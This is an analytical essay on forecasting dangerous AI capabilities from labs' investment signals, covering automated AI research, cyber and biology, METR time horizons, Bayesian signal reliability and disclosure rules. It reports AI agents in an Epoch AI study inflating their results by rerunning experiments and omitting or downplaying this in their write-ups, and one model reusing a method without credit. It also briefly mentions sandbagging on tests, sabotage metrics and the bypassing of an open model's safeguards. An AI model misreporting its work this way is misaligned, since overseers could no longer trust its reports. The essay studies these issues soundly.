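A lab that wants to teach a model accounting or virology has to find people who know the subject, but it already employs people who know AI research. Its staff write training code, run experiments and diagnose failed runs every day, and each of these jobs could become an RL task. Past experiments supply some of the answers, since the lab knows which changes improved its models. It could build thousands of environments from this material without buying any or advertising a job.

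Labs do buy some environments from outside. Kourabi and Patel report that Google DeepMind's teams have been particularly interested in environments for machine learning tasks. Coding environments help too, because much of AI research is programming. But every lab buys them for its commercial products, so these purchases don't show how much a lab is investing in automated research.

Even an investigator with access to internal data may be unable to share it. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw measurements of pretraining and RL, scores of internal models, and the amount of training compute in each domain. The compute figures are almost exactly what someone forecasting from investments would want. But Anthropic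 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research.

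The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They all knew that labs were trying to automate research but lacked a way to judge how well it was going.

Full disclosure might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Faster progress can come from AI assistance, but also from more computing power or a researcher's good idea.

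### GovAI's metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some measure how well people can oversee the research, for example by counting incidents in which a model sabotages an experiment. Others measure how far automation has gone. The table covers the metrics most useful for forecasting.

| Metric | What the lab or an outsider measures | When it changes |
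|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well models do on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test | Before automation |
| Team comparisons | How people, AI systems and mixed teams do on the same research tasks | Before automation |
| Staff surveys | How much time researchers think AI saves them | Mostly during automation |
| Researchers' time | How they divide the day between doing research and directing or reviewing AI | During automation |
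| Use of computing power | How much goes to running AI systems inside the lab | During automation |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of all research spending | During automation |
| Headcount | How many AI researchers the lab employs | Possibly late in automation |
| Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Before or during automation |

Chan and colleagues describe only the first two as leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do research tasks before a lab can hand them over. These tests are limited because most existing ones cover software engineering, and a rising score can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. The survey could also be somewhat forward-looking, since one suggested question is how much staff expect AI tools to speed up progress over the next six months.

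The spending measures reflect automation that has already begun more than they predict it. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on computation and $2 billion on research staff, so capital's share is 80 percent. If AI agents take over some of the work, the lab will probably spend more on running them, and the share will rise. But the share would also rise, to 89 percent, if the lab doubled its spending on computation to train a bigger model without changing who does the research. The measure is more informative if the lab also reports what the computation was for.

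How researchers spend their time is harder to misread in this way. If a lab's researchers stopped writing and debugging code and spent most of the day prompting AI systems and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could classify what is on researchers' screens, though employees may object, and the software would miss any thinking done away from the computer.

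A lab's research headcount can rise for years even as AI gets closer to automating the work. Until AI can do the whole job, it makes each researcher more productive, so the lab may want more of them. A forecaster who waits for research vacancies to disappear might therefore see no drop until automation is nearly complete.

OpenAI has started to publish figures of this kind. By mid-August, its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computation for AI agents, Fortune reported, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). An agent-workday measures time, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents produced three times as much as people. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers spending on agents relative to labour costs and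 how researchers use their time. By then, some researchers were using up to $23,000 of computation a day, Udinmwen reports.

None of the 14 metrics tracks how many research tasks a lab trains its models on, so they do not replace the investment signals available in other domains. They may still give early warning of other dangers. A shift in how a lab's researchers spend their time would be a late sign of automated research. But if automation speeds up all of the lab's work, the same shift would be an early sign that its models' hacking or biological skills may soon improve faster than the old trend suggests. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide which lab was ahead.

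### What models can do so far

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

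If that pace continued for the 16 months until March 2028, the horizon would reach about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. A system that could complete half of projects of that length would be much like the researcher that Altman promised. The projection assumes that METR measures horizons accurately and that success on its tasks carries over to real research.

The first assumption matters fairly little for forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's rate of doubling, that error would move a forecast date by only about four months.

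The second assumption is much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on real work inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the trend by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

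METR found a similar divide in its own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two open-ended tasks that METR added because they call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, and models usually matched or beat skilled people at the coding and optimisation tasks in the study.

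Epoch AI tested AI models on a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

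On a generous reading, Sol's technique improved performance 35 percent as much as SDPO did. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for this. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance variation between them. Fable 5 described this in its working as fishing for better checkpoints (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A lab using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time they saved.

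The SDPO paper was probably in the pretraining data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble making a known one work.

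This is only one task, and it sets a high standard because SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish. Many human researchers with the same computing budget would also fail to invent something as good. Still, models showed similar weaknesses in other work tests. In November, when Hong gave them research tasks from Epoch AI's own work, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings.

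These results are compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. A lab can get a large speed-up from agents that write code and monitor training runs while people choose the ideas. This division of labour also matches what labs can easily train AI to do. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which labs have deliberately targeted and where software can check the answers. A forecaster could have expected AI to take over the checkable parts of research first, but would have found it harder to estimate how much that alone would speed up a lab.

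### Cyber, biology and AI research compared

The entries on lead time are rough. The cyber figure comes from a single case, and biology has no dated arrival to measure from.

| | Cyber | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | High for exploits, lower for stealth and choice of target | Low for laboratory work, better for written questions | High for code and training results, low for choosing ideas |
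| Visibility of inputs | Some postings and suppliers, but much free raw material | High for laboratories and partnerships, low for training on text | Goals are public, training is mostly hidden |
| Dual use | The same skills help defenders and attackers | Visible spending is overwhelmingly for medicine | The commercial goal is itself the capability of concern |
| Likely lead time | Four to six months before Mythos Preview's announcement | Longest for a new physical laboratory, perhaps none for general knowledge | 11 months for OpenAI's first goal, but little notice of the actual speed-up |

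Dual use makes investment hardest to interpret in biology, where an observer can see a lot of it and still not know whether any of it matters for weapons. This is least of a problem in AI research, because OpenAI is already known to want an automated researcher. Outsiders don't know how far the lab has got, and they learn more about that from long, open-ended tests than from anything the lab buys.

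Automating AI research could also shorten the warning time for hacking and biology. If a lab needs six months to train a much better hacking model on a new set of tasks, and automation doubles the speed of its work, the same investment would give only about three months' notice. Biology should be less affected as long as training depends on real experiments, because automation doesn't make cells grow faster.

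## How often would the signals mislead, arrive late or stay hidden?

Nobody has measured how often investment signals turn out to be right, and there are too few dated cases to try. Even if a signal had preceded three out of four jumps in capability, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true hit rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. The calculations below therefore use invented rates to show how reliable a signal has to be before it should change anyone's mind.

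### Labs that invest in everything

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a lab's next model will cross a capability threshold for hacking. The lab then advertises for people to build hacking tasks. How far the forecaster should raise the estimate depends on two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often such an advertisement appears when the capability does follow. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it appears when the capability doesn't follow. If P is the probability before the signal, Bayes' rule gives the probability after it:

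P × H / (P × H + (1 − P) × F)

Of 1,000 hypothetical labs in this position, 100 will soon have the capability. With a hit rate of 90 percent, 90 of those 100 advertise. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, 90 of the other 900 also advertise. An advertisement therefore raises the probability that a lab will soon have the capability from 10 percent to 50 percent (90 out of 180). If the false-alarm rate is 60 percent, 540 of the other 900 advertise, and the probability rises only to about 14 percent (90 out of 630).

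| Hit rate (invented) | False-alarm rate (invented) | Probability after a signal | Probability after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |

The second row is probably more accurate than the first for the largest labs, because a lab that wants to improve in every domain will eventually advertise in most of them. The third row describes a skill that labs often acquire without visible preparation, as Anthropic did when Opus 5 got better at hacking. In that case, finding no advertisement lowers the probability only from 10 percent to about 6.

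Rare signs are worth more than common ones, even if they miss most cases. Suppose that only 30 percent of labs about to gain the capability advertise for someone who has written browser exploits, but 2 percent of other labs do. Seeing that advertisement would raise the probability that a lab is about to gain the capability from 10 to 63 percent. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to 7 percent, which would give a forecaster little reassurance.

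Weak signals matter less when progress is fast, because the forecaster already expects the capability. If the forecaster's initial estimate is 50 percent instead of 10, a signal with a 90 percent hit rate and a 60 percent false-alarm rate raises it only to 60 percent.

Collecting more advertisements helps little when they come from the same hiring plan. A forecaster who treated three advertisements like those in the second row as independent evidence would arrive at 27 percent, but if all three came from one plan, the correct figure would still be 14 percent.

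A different kind of evidence raises the estimate more. Suppose the latest model often gets most of the way through an exploit, as Opus 4.8 did in the Firefox test, and that such partial success has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Adding this to the job posting raises the estimate from 14 to 57 percent, if the two signs don't tend to be wrong in the same cases.

### Six months at the current pace

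The public signs of Anthropic's cyber work appeared four to six months before it announced Mythos Preview. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. That would take it from 27 hours to about 86, or from three or four days of skilled work to two weeks. Someone who reads a job posting in January and prepares for a model only slightly better than January's would therefore be underprepared by July.

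Written assessments can also go out of date within months. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* described models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously" in sensitive domains such as cybersecurity. In April, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The same review warns that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommends tracking several indicators in real time.

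Whether six months is enough depends on who has to act. Security teams with access to a strong model can do a lot in that time. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But someone still has to write, test and install each fix. Some called a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October "Black October", and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that incident responders were under strain.

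Legislators need longer because, as Chan and colleagues point out, understanding a new technology's effects and developing a response already takes years. A government that starts drafting a law when it sees a job posting will almost certainly finish after the model is in use. It could, however, use powers and staff it already has, for example by asking the lab for early access to test the model. The 2026 forecasting review favours building testing expertise and systems for tracking capabilities now, since governments will need them whichever forecast proves right. With those in place, even a few months' warning is useful, because governments need the signal only to decide where to direct them.

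### Labs that follow

Warning times are likely to be shorter still for labs that follow a leader. The first lab to teach a model a skill has to find out which tasks work and how to grade them. Later labs can copy whatever the leader publishes, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable.

They can also learn from the leader's outputs. In distillation, a lab gives a stronger model thousands of problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The stronger model does work that the lab would otherwise have to pay specialists for. This could be cheap. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task on cyber tasks that it solved every time, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). At that price, 10,000 worked solutions would cost about $150,000. The leader can try to detect and block such requests,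 but outsiders would see no job posting or supplier contract.

The followers that matter most for misuse are labs that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are public, the lab can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June, had similar cyber skill to Opus 4.6, released in February.

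Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on August 14. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model, so all the gains came from post-training rather than a larger model or better pretraining. This gives outsiders a cleaner comparison than any between Anthropic's models. The two releases were 59 days apart, so even a signal that appeared on the day GLM-5.2 came out would have given less than two months' warning.

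Accounts differ on how far Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model. The model card calls the skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. These accounts are compatible if hacking tasks were one part of a broad training mix. In that case, Z.ai was partly aiming for the skill and was surprised only by how strong it became. General improvement probably contributed too, as the model also became much better at coding. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6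 to 28.3.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

In April, Millidge predicted that open-weight models could probably match Mythos Preview's hacking skill within a year. The table compares Z.ai's own results with scores reported earlier for Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits | 39 | 130 | 157 |
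| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | about 62% |

GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos Preview on CyberGym but behind on the two exploitation tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench. The comparison is only approximate. Z.ai ran 869 ExploitGym tasks with a six-hour limit, whereas Mythos Preview's score is out of 898. On ExploitBench, Z.ai combined what its model achieved across three revisions of each task, which tends to give a higher score than averaging single attempts, so the real gap is probably wider than the reported eight points.

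Other assessments disagree about whether this counts as a match. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and named GLM-5.3. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports the company's decision to restrict its own model and makes a competitor look reckless. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the same findings more cautiously. Lambert, who is generally sympathetic to open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview had set.

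Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that GLM-5.3 fell a little short of Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems weakest at complete attacks. It finished 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leaders. Z.ai itself says the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deep exploitation or whole operations.

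Millidge's prediction had therefore largely come true in a little over four months, though some of the gap in exploitation remained. GLM-5.3 also improved through post-training alone, as he expected, but that doesn't establish whether he was right about how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

The date of the leader's last release may be a better guide to when followers will catch up than anything the followers buy. Adding AISI's gap of four to seven months to April 7 gives a window from early August to early November, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week into it. A forecaster could have calculated this window in July without knowing about Z.ai's hiring. AISI had cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and one success doesn't make the rule reliable. But the rule is easy to apply, even if a follower conceals its training completely.

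The lag matters because a follower's model may lack the leader's protections. Z.ai planned to delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls. Even so, Fasano and colleagues got past the released model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Serious harm may still arrive later than the capability. Lambert wrote that more than a month after the release he saw little public evidence that much had changed. After the October disclosures he largely kept to this view, but said he was nervous about it. He pointed to an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from a Firefox visitor's computer. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page and then use the copied files. Those steps give defenders some extra time, though nobody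 knows how much.

### Secrecy and relabelling

A lab can keep a programme hidden without lying about it, by building tasks in-house or buying exclusive rights to them so that fewer outsiders know the tasks exist. Labs have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, so a confidential contract isn't evidence of anything sinister.

Labs would have another reason to disguise their hiring if they knew outsiders were watching it. If journalists or regulators started to treat "Cybersecurity RL" as an alarming job title, a lab could advertise the same work as "Code RL" and describe the tasks as software reliability. The two fields overlap so much that this would hardly be dishonest. Relabelling would be harder in virology, because a job that requires growing viruses is difficult to present as software work.

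Concealment makes both the presence and the absence of a signal weaker evidence. The best signal in the first table has a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate. If half of the labs that are building the capability hide their work, the hit rate falls to 45 percent. The false-alarm rate stays the same, because labs with nothing to hide keep advertising. Seeing the signal then raises the probability that a lab is building the capability from 10 to 33 percent instead of 50, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 6 percent instead of 1.

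Hiding the signals causes problems for a lab, though. A vague job advertisement attracts fewer of the right people, which Anthropic has given as its reason for naming exact harms in some job titles. A lab that needs a rare kind of expert has to tell somebody what the work is, and if it stops using suppliers, it has to do all the building and checking itself. Hiding causes the fewest problems for work on hacking, where labs need the least outside help.

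When researchers stop publishing on a subject, their silence can also reveal that the work has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their research had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

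Flerov could draw this conclusion because fission had recently been one of the most active subjects in physics, so there was no innocent reason for everyone to drop it at once. The same reasoning applies when a lab stops publishing something it has always published. If, again with invented numbers, such a lab would leave out its usual hacking results 50 percent of the time when it had something to hide and 5 percent of the time otherwise, an omission would raise the probability that it was hiding something from 10 percent to 53 percent.

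Labs' disclosure habits are not yet regular enough for an omission to be strong evidence. The missing denial of cyber training in Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5, for example, may mean that the company changed its training, or only that an editor cut a sentence. If Anthropic had denied such training for ten models in a row, the omission would be much stronger evidence of a change. Similarly, a lab that stops advertising a job may simply have filled it. Forecasters therefore need long records, such as Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings, to tell whether an omission is unusual.

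### What labs have to disclose

The simplest way to deal with secrecy is to require labs to tell someone what they train their models to do. Existing rules come close but do not require this in a form that would help much.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage serious risks, including risks from models they use internally. A company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The act doesn't require a lab to reveal which skills it trained a model for or how many training tasks it used. A lab could therefore buy 10,000 hacking tasks without disclosing them and still comply with the act.

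In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories have to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code goes further than the Californian act on training, because it requires a high-level description of each model's training method and data. But "reinforcement learning on software tasks" might satisfy that requirement whether or not the tasks included exploits. Signatories also have to estimate when a model will exceed the highest level of risk that their existing models have reached. An honest estimate would be better evidence than job postings, but it goes to a regulator, and outsiders may see only a summary.

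The labs' own frameworks add little. They typically cover how a company identifies risks, where its thresholds lie, which safeguards it will use, when it might pause and who decides, but not what it trains its models on. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which are the ones that investment signals would be least likely to reveal. Labs have revised their frameworks since then, so the scores may be out of date.

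A more useful rule would require labs to report the number of training tasks and the amount of computing power in each dangerous domain, compared with their previous model. This would distinguish a lab that always does some cyber training from one that has just increased it tenfold. METR has already seen computing figures by domain at Anthropic, so at least one lab collects them. The rule could define a hacking task by what its grader rewards, such as causing a crash or gaining access to a forbidden file, so that labs couldn't avoid reporting tasks by relabelling them.

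Labs would object that such figures help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting evidence from METR's review. Confidential reporting to governments, which Chan and colleagues propose for their own metrics, would partly meet this objection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that labs might share sensitive data through a trusted consortium. It says that few are likely to volunteer while their competitors stay silent, so industry agreements or government help could play a role. It also argues that, for automated research, outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable than shared data. The same is probably true of hacking and biology, where outsiders would have much less need to interpret job postings if labs disclosed their training.

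### Capability tests also lag

Combining investment signals with capability tests reduces false alarms, but tests have delays too. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early mathematical model of the problem. In the model, each AI system has a true level of danger, which testers estimate as the highest level that any of their tests detects. A test can miss a danger but can't report one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high and usually too low.

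If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k, the chance that they reveal that a system has passed a threshold y* is

1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

The chance is zero when the system crosses the threshold and grows as the system moves further past it. The sensitivities in this example are invented.

| Distance past the threshold | Weak tests (k = 0.5) | Strong tests (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
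| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | over 99% |

If models advance by one unit a month, the weak tests have a 37 percent chance of still missing the crossing after two months, and the strong tests have a 2 percent chance. With faster progress, a model will be further past the threshold when testers catch up after any fixed delay, although the chance of a miss at a given distance stays the same.

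Bova and colleagues blame slow detection on uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and on competition between labs. Either can keep testers from building good tests or decision-makers from acting on the results. They recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that testers have suitable tests if capabilities advance suddenly.

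Investment signals could help with that division. If a lab starts recruiting virologists to build graders, testers would have a good reason to write harder virology tests before the lab's next model exists, even though nobody could conclude from the hiring that the model will be dangerous. After a false alarm, the testers would have done some unnecessary work, but they may need the tests later anyway.

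The 2024 model is a way of thinking about tests and doesn't measure how good real tests are. It puts all dangers on a single scale and leaves out false alarms, the main weakness of investment signals. It also can't represent an AI system that deliberately does badly on a test.

### The case against trip wires

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises against automatic responses, even to demonstrated capabilities. Turning an investment signal into a trip wire would create such a response, for example "if a lab buys more than 1,000 hacking tasks, regulators suspend its next release". AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single one of these events led to a dramatic change in policy. According to the review, this is because people find it hard to specify a threshold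 in advance, argue about its importance when a model reaches it, and can't know beforehand which response will suit the circumstances.

Investment signals would make even worse trip wires. With a 90 percent hit rate and a 60 percent false-alarm rate, six out of seven alarms would be false. A lab could also avoid triggering the rule in the example by buying only 999 tasks or building its own.

A good argument against discretion is that it lets labs and governments put off a decision indefinitely. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. A lab or government that has promised to act has fewer excuses for not doing so when acting becomes expensive.

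As a compromise, the forecasting review suggests deciding in advance when to reconsider plans, but not what the new plans should be. It suggests reconsidering them when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when AI systems carry out more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, the first could happen by about May 2027, counting two working weeks as "several" and success half the time as good enough. For security, the review recommends acting on demonstrated capabilities before release and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines.

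A more expensive response needs a stronger signal to justify it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the capability arrives, it is worth taking when the probability of arrival is above C/L. Suppose the loss is $20 million. Extra testing that costs $1 million is worthwhile above 5 percent, while a delay that costs $8 million is worthwhile only above 40 percent. A job posting that raises the probability to 14 percent would justify the testing but not the delay. If the tests then showed partial success and raised the probability to 57 percent, the delay would be justified too. If the probability is still about 6 percent when the lab shows no sign of working on the capability, the testing is worthwhile even without a signal.
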